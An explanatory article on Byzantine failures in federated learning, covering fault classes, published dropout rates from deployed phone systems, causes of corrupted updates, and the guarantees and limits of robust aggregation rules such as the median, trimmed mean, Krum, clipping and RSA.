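# Unreliable devices as a source of Byzantine failures in federated learning

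## Federated learning and the Byzantine fault model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones or sensors. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called its update. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used it for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

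The operator of a federated learning system does not own the devices and cannot look at their data. Batteries run down, connections fail, programs have bugs, and occasionally someone may want the model to go wrong. McMahan and colleagues left aside some practical issues, including "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" (a client is a device). Researchers have often called both kinds of failure Byzantine, although a device that never responds withholds information from the model, while one that sends a corrupted update puts false information into it.

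### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe how a round runs in Google's production system for Android phones:

1. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection check in with the server, which selects some of them, typically a few hundred.
2. The server sends each selected phone the current model and a training program.
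3. Each phone runs the program on its own data.
4. The phones send back their updates. The server adds these up as they arrive and ignores any phone that misses the deadline.
5. If enough phones have reported in time, the server applies the combined update to the model. Otherwise it abandons the round and the model stays as it was.

A selected phone that fails to deliver its update is a dropout, and one that delivers it after most others or after the deadline is a straggler. The server selects more phones than it needs because it expects some of each.

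In step 3 the phone usually runs stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its examples, works out in which direction each of the model's parameters should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves them a little that way, and goes on to the next batch. If $w_t$ is the model that the server sent out and $w^k$ is the model that device $k$ ends up with, the update is $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server then combines the updates by federated averaging:

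$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in R_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in R_t} n_k$$

Here $R_t$ is the set of devices that reported in time and $n_k$ is the number of training examples on device $k$, so a device with twice as many examples counts twice as much. The justification for these weights is that if every device took a single step using all of its data, the weighted average would equal the step taken by one computer holding all of those devices' data. The equality no longer holds when devices take many steps before they report, as they do in practice. For that case, McMahan and colleagues relied on experiment. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad. When both models had started from the same parameters, as all devices do in each round of federated averaging, the average beat either model alone.

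Suppose the model has one parameter and three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their updates are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, so the weighted average is −0.01. If the third phone drops out, the server averages the other two and gets +0.125, so the parameter increases instead of decreasing. If the third phone instead reports −1,000 because of a memory error, the average is about −600 and the model is useless. With several hundred phones, one dropout would barely change the average, but a large enough wrong update still would change it noticeably. In Google's version, each phone also reports its own example count, $n_k$, so a faulty phone can get both its weight and its update wrong.

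### Phones, organisations and their data

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In "cross-device" learning, the participants are phones or small machines. There may be billions of them, but only a fraction are available at any moment. The server typically selects between 50 and 5,000 for each round and does not identify them individually. Each device will probably take part at most once in training a given model. In "cross-silo" learning, the participants are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100. They are almost always available, the server identifies each one, and most take part in every round.

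The setting affects how much the server can learn about a faulty device and how much harm that device can do. A server that hears from the same ten hospitals in every round can keep a record of how each has behaved, whereas a server that trains on phones hears from different ones each time. But each hospital supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, while one phone among 500 supplies 0.2% of them in a single round. If the server limits the size of each update, one faulty phone does little harm, though one faulty hospital may still do a lot.

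In both settings the data differ from one member to the next, which is called data heterogeneity. One of the survey's examples is the kangaroo, which lives only in Australia and in zoos. If phones train a model to sort photographs by what they show, those in Australia hold many pictures of kangaroos and those elsewhere hold almost none, so the Australian updates push the model in a direction that few others share. All of these phones are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol whenever they report. But to a server that sees only the updates, a small group of phones under an attacker's control could look the same as the Australian phones. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences, warn that defences can discard honest updates as outliers for this reason.

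Heterogeneity also means that the devices reporting in a given round are not a random sample of all devices. Phones tend to qualify for training at night, when they are charging and idle, so their availability depends on their time zone. Phones in Australia, for example, tend to report together and to be missing together.

### Classes of fault

Engineers who build systems out of many cooperating computers had sorted faults into classes long before federated learning existed. A 1993 survey by Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, arranges them from the most restricted to the least. Four of the classes matter most here:

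| Class | What the machine does | Example on a phone | What reaches the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Halts or loses its internal state | The battery dies during training | Nothing |
| Omission | Fails to send or receive a required message | The connection drops during the upload | Nothing in this round |
| Timing (lateness) | Finishes outside its time frame | A slow processor misses the deadline | A correct update, too late |
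| Byzantine | Anything at all | A bug scrambles the update, or an attacker writes it | An update that may be wrong in any way |

Each class contains the ones above it, since arbitrary behavior includes doing nothing. A system that tolerates a wide class of faults therefore also tolerates the narrower ones, though tolerating the wider class usually takes more resources. In *Atomic broadcast*, for example, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1995) derived a family of protocols that tolerate progressively wider classes: omissions, then lateness, then a form of Byzantine failure.

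The term Byzantine comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals who must agree on whether to attack or retreat although some of them are traitors. Lamport later recalled that he wanted a memorable story because the dining philosophers problem had drawn more attention than he thought it deserved. He first made the generals Albanian because he thought nobody in that closed country would object. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine instead.

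Barborak and colleagues trace the problem behind the story to the 1970s and the design of a computer system for controlling aircraft. The designers had to keep several clocks in step even if one was faulty. They could not prove that a broken clock would fail in any particular way, so they assumed nothing about how it would behave. Byzantine faults therefore included accidents from the start, which makes the story's traitors a little misleading.

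In the generals' problem, a treacherous general does damage by telling different colleagues different things. The 1993 survey therefore has a separate, narrower class, "incorrect computation", for a machine that gives everyone the same wrong answer. In federated learning, each device reports only to one server, so the distinction matters much less, and researchers in the field call wrong updates Byzantine.

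The second difference is that federated learning has a trusted referee, its server, while the generals have none. The generals need at least $3t+1$ in all to tolerate $t$ traitors. With a trusted referee and machines that all perform the same calculation, $2t+1$ are enough, because the correct answer always has a majority. But in federated learning each device works from its own data, so no two honest updates agree exactly and the server cannot simply take a vote. Instead, it can use robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of a minority of arbitrary ones. A simple version takes the median of the reported values for each parameter instead of their mean.

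### The strict and the broad sense of "Byzantine"

Because the fault classes are nested, a phone that goes silent is formally Byzantine too, but it is more informative to label a fault with the narrowest class that fits. In this strict sense, a silent phone has crashed or omitted a message and is not Byzantine. A phone that sends a wrong update is Byzantine, even if the cause is a worn-out memory chip. If an attacker controls the phone, it is also malicious, but the definition of Byzantine doesn't require malice.

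Much of the literature uses the term "Byzantine" more loosely. In *RSA*, a paper on a training method designed to withstand Byzantine devices, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) write that some devices "may be highly unreliable or even easily compromised by hackers" and call all of these Byzantine. They list data corruption, communication failures and malicious attacks as causes. González and colleagues keep closer to the strict sense, describing Byzantine devices as deviating from the protocol because of hardware or software failure, corrupted data or malice.

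Using "Byzantine" for both faults and attacks is helpful because operators rarely know why a device misbehaved, and a guarantee that covers every cause spares them from having to find out. Engineers can also use the same theory whether they are worried about cheap sensors or sabotage.

The broad definition of a Byzantine device does not distinguish missing updates from wrong ones. Suppose the server selects 100 phones, of which 20 send nothing and 5 send wrong updates. Under the broad definition, 25% of the phones are Byzantine. But the server receives 80 updates and only 5 are wrong, so the Byzantine share, the fraction of received updates that come from Byzantine devices, is about 6%. A designer who prepares for 25% may choose a rule that discards far more honest updates than necessary. The mathematics in Li and colleagues is narrower than their wording. It assumes that every Byzantine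 device sends the server a value, and the server's calculation has a term for each device, so it does not cover phones that send nothing.

The broad usage also obscures how much an attacker can do that an accident cannot. Li and colleagues give two examples of a Byzantine device that defeats ordinary averaging. In one, the device reports an infinite value, which a numerical overflow could produce on any phone. In the other, it reports the exact negative of the sum of everyone else's contributions, so the total is zero and the model learns nothing. This requires knowing all the other messages, so a broken phone would not do it by chance. Both devices are Byzantine in either sense of the word, but guarding against only the first is much easier.

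### Why defenders assume the worst

Defenders nonetheless usually design for the second kind of device, because they cannot tell which kind sent an update. The server receives a long list of numbers that does not show what caused them, and the data behind them stays on the device, as the method intends. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bug that inverts the pixels of every image before training. In a data centre, an engineer would find the bug by looking at the images, but in federated learning engineers cannot look at them. They also cannot see when a user accidentally marks a good recommendation as irrelevant. An update distorted by either error might equally have come from an honest phone with unusual photographs, or from an attacker imitating one.

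A phone that sends no update is easier to investigate than one that sends a wrong update. Google's phones log each stage of a training round, so its engineers can distinguish a failed upload from training that stopped early, as Bonawitz and colleagues explain. Engineers cannot use these logs to tell whether the numbers in a successful upload are correct. Nor can Google check who sent them, because phones take part anonymously. It instead uses Android's remote attestation, which is meant to ensure that the phone and its software are genuine. This offers some protection against compromised phones, but it does not stop a content farm from using genuine phones to steer the model, a threat that the designers acknowledged and left open. A genuine phone with mislabelled data would also pass the check.

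Under these conditions, assuming the worst case is the cautious choice. Avent and colleagues treat accidental corruption as a mild form of poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of a model through false data or updates. They expect defences against deliberate corruption to work against accidental corruption too. No defence would be possible if every device could be Byzantine, so designers assume a limit on the number or fraction of devices that are, and everything they prove depends on that limit.

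Barborak and colleagues called the all-knowing adversary the safest model of a real system, but warned that defending against it would take a lot of resources. In federated learning, such defences may also reject updates from honest devices with unusual data. Avent and colleagues add that strong defences may need too much computation for many applications, and that a defender who could rule out the worst attacks might do better with a weaker one.

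Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy, can further limit what data the server can access. Devices mask their updates so that the server can recover only the sum, and only after enough devices have reported. This keeps the operator from inspecting any one person's update, which also makes bad updates harder to find.

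## What deployed systems show about device failures

Operators can count missing updates without inspecting the contents of the updates they receive, and several companies have published their counts. Google was the first, in 2019, when Bonawitz and colleagues described its production system. About 10 million phones were active each day, and up to 10,000 of them trained at the same time. On average, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out because of a computation error, a network failure or a change in eligibility, for example when the owner unplugged the phone. To compensate, the server typically selected 30% more phones than it needed.

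In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour of the day as at the quietest. Phones dropped out more often in the daytime, when their owners were more likely to pick them up and interrupt the training.

Google published the outcomes of about 1.5 million training sessions for one population of phones. In 75% of them the phone delivered its update, and in 2% it stopped before it had finished training. In another 22%, the phone finished training but tried to upload its update after the server had stopped accepting them. Most of these late phones were probably surplus rather than faulty, because a server that selects 130 phones and stops at 100 updates turns away up to 30 of them, or 23%, even if every phone works.

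Bonawitz and colleagues offered their figures only as examples, because Google had not yet tried federated learning on many kinds of application.

### Figures since 2019

Meta's dropout rate was similar. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that trained a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, and reports that up to 10% of phones dropped out. The slowest phones took more than 100 times as long to train as the fastest. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed.

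Meta could avoid the wait by selecting 30% more phones than necessary and discarding the slowest. This cut the time to process a million updates from 131 hours to 19, but the slowest phones were often the ones with the most training examples. Huba and colleagues compared the resulting models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Discarding the slow phones' updates, all of which could have been correct, raised perplexity by 7% overall and by 53% for the users with the most data.

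The latest figures come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained for 38 days. During that time, 35.5 million phones were available at least once. Of these, 8.5 million contributed to the model, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work at least once but never completed it. So 43% of the phones that received work contributed nothing.

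This figure counts phones rather than attempts, so it is not a dropout rate. A phone that failed its only attempt counts as a failure, but one that failed nine times before succeeding does not. We can still estimate a rough rate per attempt. The training ran for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 updates, or 19.5 million in total, and at least 6.5 million attempts failed. If we ignore surplus phones, at least a quarter of attempts failed. That is well above Google's range from 2019, although some of these phones may have stopped because the server had already closed the round.

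Google has since moved some of its keyboard training off the phones. Each phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Each phone had so little work to do that interruptions rarely stopped it from uploading. Phones in this system no longer calculate updates, so they cannot miscalculate them, but they can still upload bad data.

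LinkedIn has published less direct evidence. It estimated device availability from its app's usage logs before deciding whether to adopt federated learning. *FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) found that 70% of devices were on Wi-Fi, 34% had a battery level of at least 80% and 93% had a recent enough operating system. Only 22% met all three conditions. At the quietest times, the number of available devices fell to 15% of its weekly peak.

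Apple's paper *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) gives no dropout rate. The published text has the placeholder "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" where the number of phones with usable data should appear.

### Why OPPO's rate is so much higher

The phone maker OPPO uses federated learning to recommend themes for its phones. *A Robust Federated Learning Framework for Undependable Devices at Scale* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30% to 40% of the devices in this system are "undependable". OPPO and Google measured different things, so although OPPO's figure is about four times Google's, it doesn't show that OPPO's phones fail more often.

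Google's figure is the share of participating phones that failed to finish. These phones had already met Google's conditions for training when they checked in, so phones that rarely met the conditions were rarely counted. Google also ran its software only on recent Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory. OPPO's figure is based on how phones usually behave. OPPO counts a device as undependable if it often fails to meet the conditions for training, such as being on Wi-Fi, charging and having an idle processor, so that any training it starts is likely to stop early.

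Both figures could describe the same phones. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 phones are undependable. One night, 50 of these and 450 of the others meet the conditions, and the server selects all 500. If 40% of the undependable phones and 4% of the others then drop out, the server loses 20 + 18 = 38 phones, or 7.6%. OPPO would report a rate of 35% for this system, and Google would report 7.6%.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
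|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues (Google) | 6–10% | Phones that drop out | Phones taking part |
| Huba and colleagues (Meta) | Up to 10% | Phones that drop out | Phones taking part |
| Daly and colleagues (Google) | 43% | Phones that never complete any work | Phones given work over 38 days |
| Wang and colleagues (LinkedIn) | 22% | Devices that meet all three conditions | Devices using the app |
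| Wang and colleagues (OPPO) | 30–40% | Devices that often fail the conditions | Devices in the system |

The dropout rate among selected phones is the most useful number for planning a round. OPPO's number is more useful for judging whose data the model learns from. Some of OPPO's dependable devices took part more than ten times as often as others, which biases the model towards their owners. The same researchers found in simulations that undependable devices reduce accuracy. The rates in the table don't estimate the Byzantine share, because they describe phones that sent nothing or were unlikely to finish.

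### How an update goes wrong

Wrong updates have more varied causes than missing ones. Some causes affect a single phone and others affect thousands at once, which makes a large difference to the server.

Before a phone can train, a data pipeline has to turn its raw data into training examples, and a bug in that pipeline might, for example, run separate words together. The phone then trains correctly on the wrong examples and sends an update of ordinary size and format. If the bug arrived with a new version of the app, every phone with that version makes the same mistake, so the server receives many similar wrong updates. Once most phones have the new version, the correct updates look like outliers, and robust aggregation can't help because it relies on most updates being right. Ji and colleagues recommend checking the data on phones before training begins. But Apple's check is mainly meant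 to establish that enough phones have usable examples, and a pipeline can produce plenty of examples that are all wrong in the same way.

Mislabelled data are even harder to avoid, because in most of these applications nobody labels the data by hand. Google typically infers labels from what users do, such as tapping on a suggestion, and people sometimes tap by accident. The examples can also be poor, as when a phone enlarges pictures from a low-resolution camera. In either case the phone sends an update that points slightly in the wrong direction, and the server cannot detect the error. Random mistakes partly cancel out over several hundred phones, but not mistakes that many users share, such as those caused by a badly placed button.

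Outdated software often causes a missing update rather than a wrong one. Google's phones may run a version of the machine-learning software that is many months old and lacks an operation that the training program needs. Training then fails, and the server records a dropout. About once every three months, Google's engineers encountered an incompatible change that they could fix by automatically rewriting the program for older versions. Slightly fewer changes needed complex workarounds. Before releasing a training program, the engineers test it on every version it is supposed to support.

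Old bugs in the app itself are more troublesome. Stojkovic, Woodbridge and colleagues (2022) write in *Applied Federated Learning* that some of Meta's users rarely update their apps, which made it extremely difficult to keep the code free of bugs. After Meta fixes a bug, these phones may go on sending model updates affected by it. The server would then receive updates from a small group of phones that differ consistently from the rest, as it would from the Australian phones with their kangaroo pictures. Meta's engineers reduced the problem by moving some of the data preparation code into scripts that phones can download without updating the app.

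Wrong settings usually come from the operator. Google's server sends each phone instructions on how to batch its data and how many passes to make over it, so an error in these instructions affects every phone in the round. In offline simulations, Ji and colleagues found that more than three passes over each phone's data made training diverge, meaning the model got worse instead of settling down. Training also often diverged when the server's learning rate, which controls how far each combined update moves the model, was between 0.1 and 0.9. A rate of 0.0005 worked well. When the operator gets a setting wrong, the server can detect that the model is getting worse, but no phone stands out. A hospital that sets up its own software, however, can be the only participant with a wrong setting. If its updates are too large in every round, the server has a good chance of detecting the problem.

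Network faults can alter an update on its way to the server. Google encrypts this traffic, and standard encrypted connections also detect altered messages, so the server would normally reject a damaged upload and count the phone as a dropout. But if the numbers change in the phone's memory before encryption, the connection delivers them without detecting an error. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of research computing, cites a 2009 field study of larger computers in which more than 8% of memory modules had errors each year. Most of these errors came from permanent defects rather than passing disturbances such as radiation. Phones do not use memory modules of this kind, so the rate may not apply to them.

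The effect of a memory error depends on which bit changes. Computers commonly store a parameter as 32 bits, some of which hold its digits and some its exponent. Flipping the lowest bit of the value 0.01 changes it by about one part in ten million, which is too small a change for the server to detect. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$, which a simple limit on the size of each value would catch.

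### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can also produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists manufacturing defects, design bugs and temporary electrical faults as possible causes. A phone with such a defect would run the right program on the right data and still send a wrong update. As with memory errors, the update might contain an extremely large value or look normal.

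The field evidence comes mainly from data centres. Facebook began investigating silent data corruption in 2018 and had identified hundreds of affected processors by the time it published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). It found that some silent errors were repeatable and came from the processors themselves, whereas engineers had often attributed such errors to random events such as radiation. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that defective chips of every computing type used in data centres get through factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow. *ITHICA* (2026), which proposes a way to catch these errors by checking a processor's instructions, cites field studies from as late as 2026, most of which also concern data centres or other large fleets.

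The Facebook and Google studies did not cover phones or federated training, so applying their rates to either would be a guess. Phones have different chips and spend much less time on heavy calculation than servers do. But a company can test its own servers repeatedly and remove the bad ones, while the operator of a federated system has much less control over participants' phones. A repeatable defect could therefore affect every update a phone sends until its owner replaces it. The same defect in a hospital's server would do more harm, since a hospital contributes to every round.

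An attacker who controls a phone can imitate any of these faults. A crude attacker might send enormous values, which would look like a flipped bit, while a careful one would keep the update close to the size of honest updates, so it would not look unusual to the server. Attacks therefore have no distinctive symptom, and the number of phones an attacker could realistically control matters as much as what each phone sends.

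### Errors that leave no record

Like Google, Meta logs each step of a phone's work. Its engineers check that the successes and failures at one step add up to the successes at the step before, so they can see where phones drop out. A phone that sends a plausible but wrong update counts as a success at every step.

Privacy protections make wrong updates hard to investigate. Google's server holds individual updates only in memory while it adds them up, and keeps no log of them that an intruder could steal. If a model turns out badly, engineers cannot examine the updates that went into it. Meta's logs give each session a random temporary number, which makes it hard to follow one phone over time. These measures help explain why the operators report dropout rates but no comparable rate for wrong updates, which cannot be estimated even roughly from the published figures.

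Engineers can still find some errors by testing the finished model. Google tests each new model on a sample of users and compares it with the existing one, so engineers should notice a fault that does obvious harm before the model reaches everyone. But they cannot tell from a poor result alone which phones caused it, or whether any did. A fault that affects only a few inputs might not change the overall result enough for anyone to notice.

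The incidents operators have described were accidents. In one case, Google found from its logs that phones were training when they should not have been, and in another that far more phones were dropping out than expected. None of the operators cited here reports a deliberate attack on a deployed federated system. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one could easily go undetected and a company that did detect one might prefer not to publicise it. The evidence on poisoning comes from experiments. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), for example, measures the risk to a system that uses ordinary federated averaging and has no defence against poisoning. It criticises earlier experiments for giving every device the same computing power and similar data, conditions that no operator of a phone network could expect.

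## Proofs about wrong updates: what one device can do and what robust aggregation guarantees

Researchers can prove how much damage a wrong update could do and how far a server can limit it, even though operators' records can't be used to tell how often phones send one. They usually assume that a Byzantine device can send any numbers, chosen with full knowledge of the honest updates. The resulting guarantees therefore also cover accidental errors, but they depend on assumptions about the honest devices that real phones often violate.

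### Why one update can move an average anywhere

Suppose five phones train a model with one parameter. Four honest phones report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a faulty one reports −100. The mean is −96/5 = −19.2, so a server that uses the mean moves the parameter a long way in the wrong direction. The median of the five values is 1.0, which is also the mean of the honest four. If the server instead discards the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, it gets about 0.97.

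The mean can end up anywhere because nothing limits the fifth value. The honest values add up to 4, so a fifth value of $b$ gives a mean of $(4+b)/5$. A report of 31 makes the mean 7, and a report of −4 makes it 0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of any weighted sum. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ from $n$ updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero, one Byzantine device can make the result equal any vector $U$ by sending

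$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i x_i\Big)$$

Federated averaging is a weighted sum of this kind. Weighting phones by their number of examples therefore offers no protection, and neither does adding honest phones, because the Byzantine device can send a larger number. The server could give that device a weight of zero, but only if it knew which device was Byzantine.

A useful aggregation rule has to stay close to the average of the honest updates without knowing which ones they are. Resisting Byzantine updates is not enough by itself. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always outputs zero is immune to such updates, but its model learns nothing.

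### Median and trimmed mean

In the formulas that follow, $n$ is the number of updates that reach the server in a round, $f$ is the number of these that are Byzantine, and $d$ is the number of parameters in the model. Researchers call the median taken separately for each parameter the coordinate-wise median:

$$[\mathrm{Med}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \mathrm{median}(x_{1,k},\dots,x_{n,k})$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, discards the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest, and averages the rest:

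$$\mathrm{TM}_k = \frac{x_{(f+1),k} + x_{(f+2),k} + \dots + x_{(n-f),k}}{n-2f}$$

Here $\mathrm{TM}_k$ is the result for parameter $k$, and $x_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest value that the devices report for it. Both rules tolerate any $f$ below $n/2$. Byzantine values can remain after trimming, but only if they lie within the range of the honest values. The server needs an upper limit on $f$ to know how much to trim, whereas the median needs no such setting. With 100 updates and $f = 10$, the server discards 20 values for every parameter, and at least 10 of them are honest.

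Yin and colleagues worked out how accurate these rules are when all devices draw their data independently from the same source. They assumed that the gradients, the directions in which each example would move the model, do not vary too much and do not have very lopsided or long-tailed distributions. If each device holds $s$ examples and a fraction $\alpha$ of devices is Byzantine, then no method can guarantee an error below the order of

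$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

This lower limit applies to strongly convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The term $1/\sqrt{n}$ is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more devices take part, while the term $\alpha$ doesn't. With 400 devices, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.05, so a Byzantine share of 5% contributes about as much error as sampling does, leaving constants aside. Beyond that point, adding devices reduces the error only slightly unless the Byzantine share also falls.

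The trimmed mean reaches this limit, up to constants and logarithms. The proven error bound for the median has an extra term of order $1/s$, which matters when each device has little data. For 6,500 phones with 100 examples each, the extra term is 0.01, while the sampling error $1/\sqrt{sn}$ is about 0.0012. The median could therefore lose some accuracy even if every phone works correctly.

Both rules treat each parameter separately, so small errors in individual parameters can add up in a model with millions of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times that of the best known methods, which consider all $d$ parameters together. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 in the worst case.

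### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. For each update, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then applies the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

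where $N_i$ is the set of those $n-f-2$ neighbours. With the five phones above and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, the updates of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −100 scores about 20,400. Krum selects 1.0.

Each score must ignore the farthest updates, because if it included the distances to all other updates, two Byzantine devices could cooperate to make the server choose one of theirs. A more cautious server could average the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together, a rule known as minimum-diameter averaging. But with 100 updates and $f = 10$, it might have to compare about 17 trillion subsets, while Krum needs only the distances between pairs.

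The original proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so Krum tolerates up to 48 Byzantine updates out of 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises the limit to any $f < n/2$ by slightly enlarging the set of neighbours.

The original proof's assumptions about honest devices are more restrictive. Their updates must be independent, come from the same distribution and be correct on average. They must also have little noise compared with the length of the true gradient. For 100 updates with $f = 10$, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about 5% of the gradient's length. Devices can halve the noise by using batches four times as large. But the gradient gets shorter as the model approaches its best setting, so the condition eventually fails. The proof then no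 longer guarantees that the update Krum chooses points in a useful direction.

Krum also discards every update except one. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer, and engineers often prefer it. Both rules need the distances between individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides from the server.

### Norm bounding

Norm bounding shrinks any update that is longer than a limit $C$ and leaves the others alone:

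$$\mathrm{clip}(x, C) = x \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

The server then averages the results. With $C = 2$, the faulty update of −100 becomes −2 and the mean of the five updates is 0.4, which is off by 0.6, compared with 20.2 for the plain mean. If no honest update exceeds the limit, $f$ Byzantine devices can move the average away from the honest mean by at most $2fC/n$. This bound holds even if the devices have dissimilar data, and it does not suddenly fail when half of them are Byzantine. In a round of 500 phones, one faulty phone moves the average by at most $C/250$.

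This protection is only partial. Even if the four honest phones all reported 1.0, the server would still get 0.4, whereas the median would be 1.0. An update that is wrong but shorter than $C$ passes through unchanged. The server also has to do the clipping itself, because a Byzantine device can skip it. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026), each device clips its own gradients for privacy, and the server relies on a separate robust aggregation rule for protection.

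A refinement called centred clipping measures each update's distance from the server's current estimate of the honest mean instead of from zero. The server moves any update beyond a set clipping distance closer to the estimate, averages the updates, and repeats from the new estimate. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that this rule tolerates any Byzantine share below one half. Their proof calculates the clipping distance using the spread and mean of the honest updates, which a real server can only estimate.

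### RSA and the sign of the difference

The rules above combine the updates of a round into one. RSA, the training method of Li and colleagues, instead lets every device keep its own copy of the model and pulls the copies towards each other. Each device $i$ trains its copy $x_i$ on its own data, with a penalty $\lambda \lVert x_i - x_0 \rVert_1$ for differing from the server's model $x_0$. The devices send their copies to the server, which changes its model by

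$$x_0 \leftarrow x_0 - \eta\Big(\nabla f_0(x_0) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(x_0 - x_i)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f_0$ is a term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The sign function works on each parameter separately. It is −1 if the device's value is higher than the server's and +1 if it is lower, so a device can only push each parameter up or down by a fixed amount, $\eta\lambda$.

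Suppose the server's parameter is 0.5, $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, and the five devices hold models of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100. Four devices push the parameter up and one pushes it down, so, ignoring $f_0$, it moves to 0.53. The result would be the same if the faulty device had sent 0.4 instead of −100, because only the number of Byzantine devices matters, not the size of their messages.

Li and colleagues proved that RSA approaches the honest devices' best model even when the devices have different data, but with a remaining error of order $\lambda^2 f^2$. Doubling the number of Byzantine devices can thus quadruple this error. A small $\lambda$ reduces the error, but the devices then fail to agree on a common model. Full agreement requires a larger $\lambda$ when any honest device has unusual data that pull its model strongly away from the shared solution, which makes RSA more vulnerable.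 Li and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ somewhat below the value needed for full agreement to limit the influence of Byzantine devices.

The proof also requires a strongly convex problem. The neural networks that phones usually train don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, although the limit on each device's influence still does.

### Why no rule works at one half

Suppose five devices send 0, five send 1, and up to five of the ten may be Byzantine. The server should output whatever value the honest devices agree on, which is 0 if only the first five are honest and 1 if only the second five are. It receives the same ten numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them. If the second five sent one million instead of 1, the error would be correspondingly larger. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023)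 uses an example of this kind to prove that every robust rule needs $n > 2f$.

RSA is no exception to the limit of one half. Its error bound stays finite when half the devices are Byzantine, but the bound grows with $\lambda^2$, and the $\lambda$ needed to reach the honest solution can be arbitrarily large.

The argument assumes that the server has only the updates to judge devices by. Li and colleagues mention methods in which the server also holds some trustworthy data and uses it to score the devices. These methods can work even with a single honest device. But an operator often adopts federated learning because it lacks such data, and a small sample might not represent phones with unusual users.

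### The cost of heterogeneity

Even when far fewer than half the devices are Byzantine, differences between honest devices leave an error that no aggregation rule can remove. Suppose ten devices report, up to two of them may be Byzantine, and the server receives eight updates of 0 and two of 1. The two 1s may come from Byzantine devices, in which case the honest mean is 0. They may instead come from honest phones with unusual data, while two of the phones that reported 0 are Byzantine. The honest updates are then six 0s and two 1s, with a mean of 0.25. The server cannot distinguish these cases. Outputting 0 risks an error of 0.25. Outputting 0.125 limits the error to 0.125, but the result is then wrong even in the first case, where all the honest devices agree exactly.

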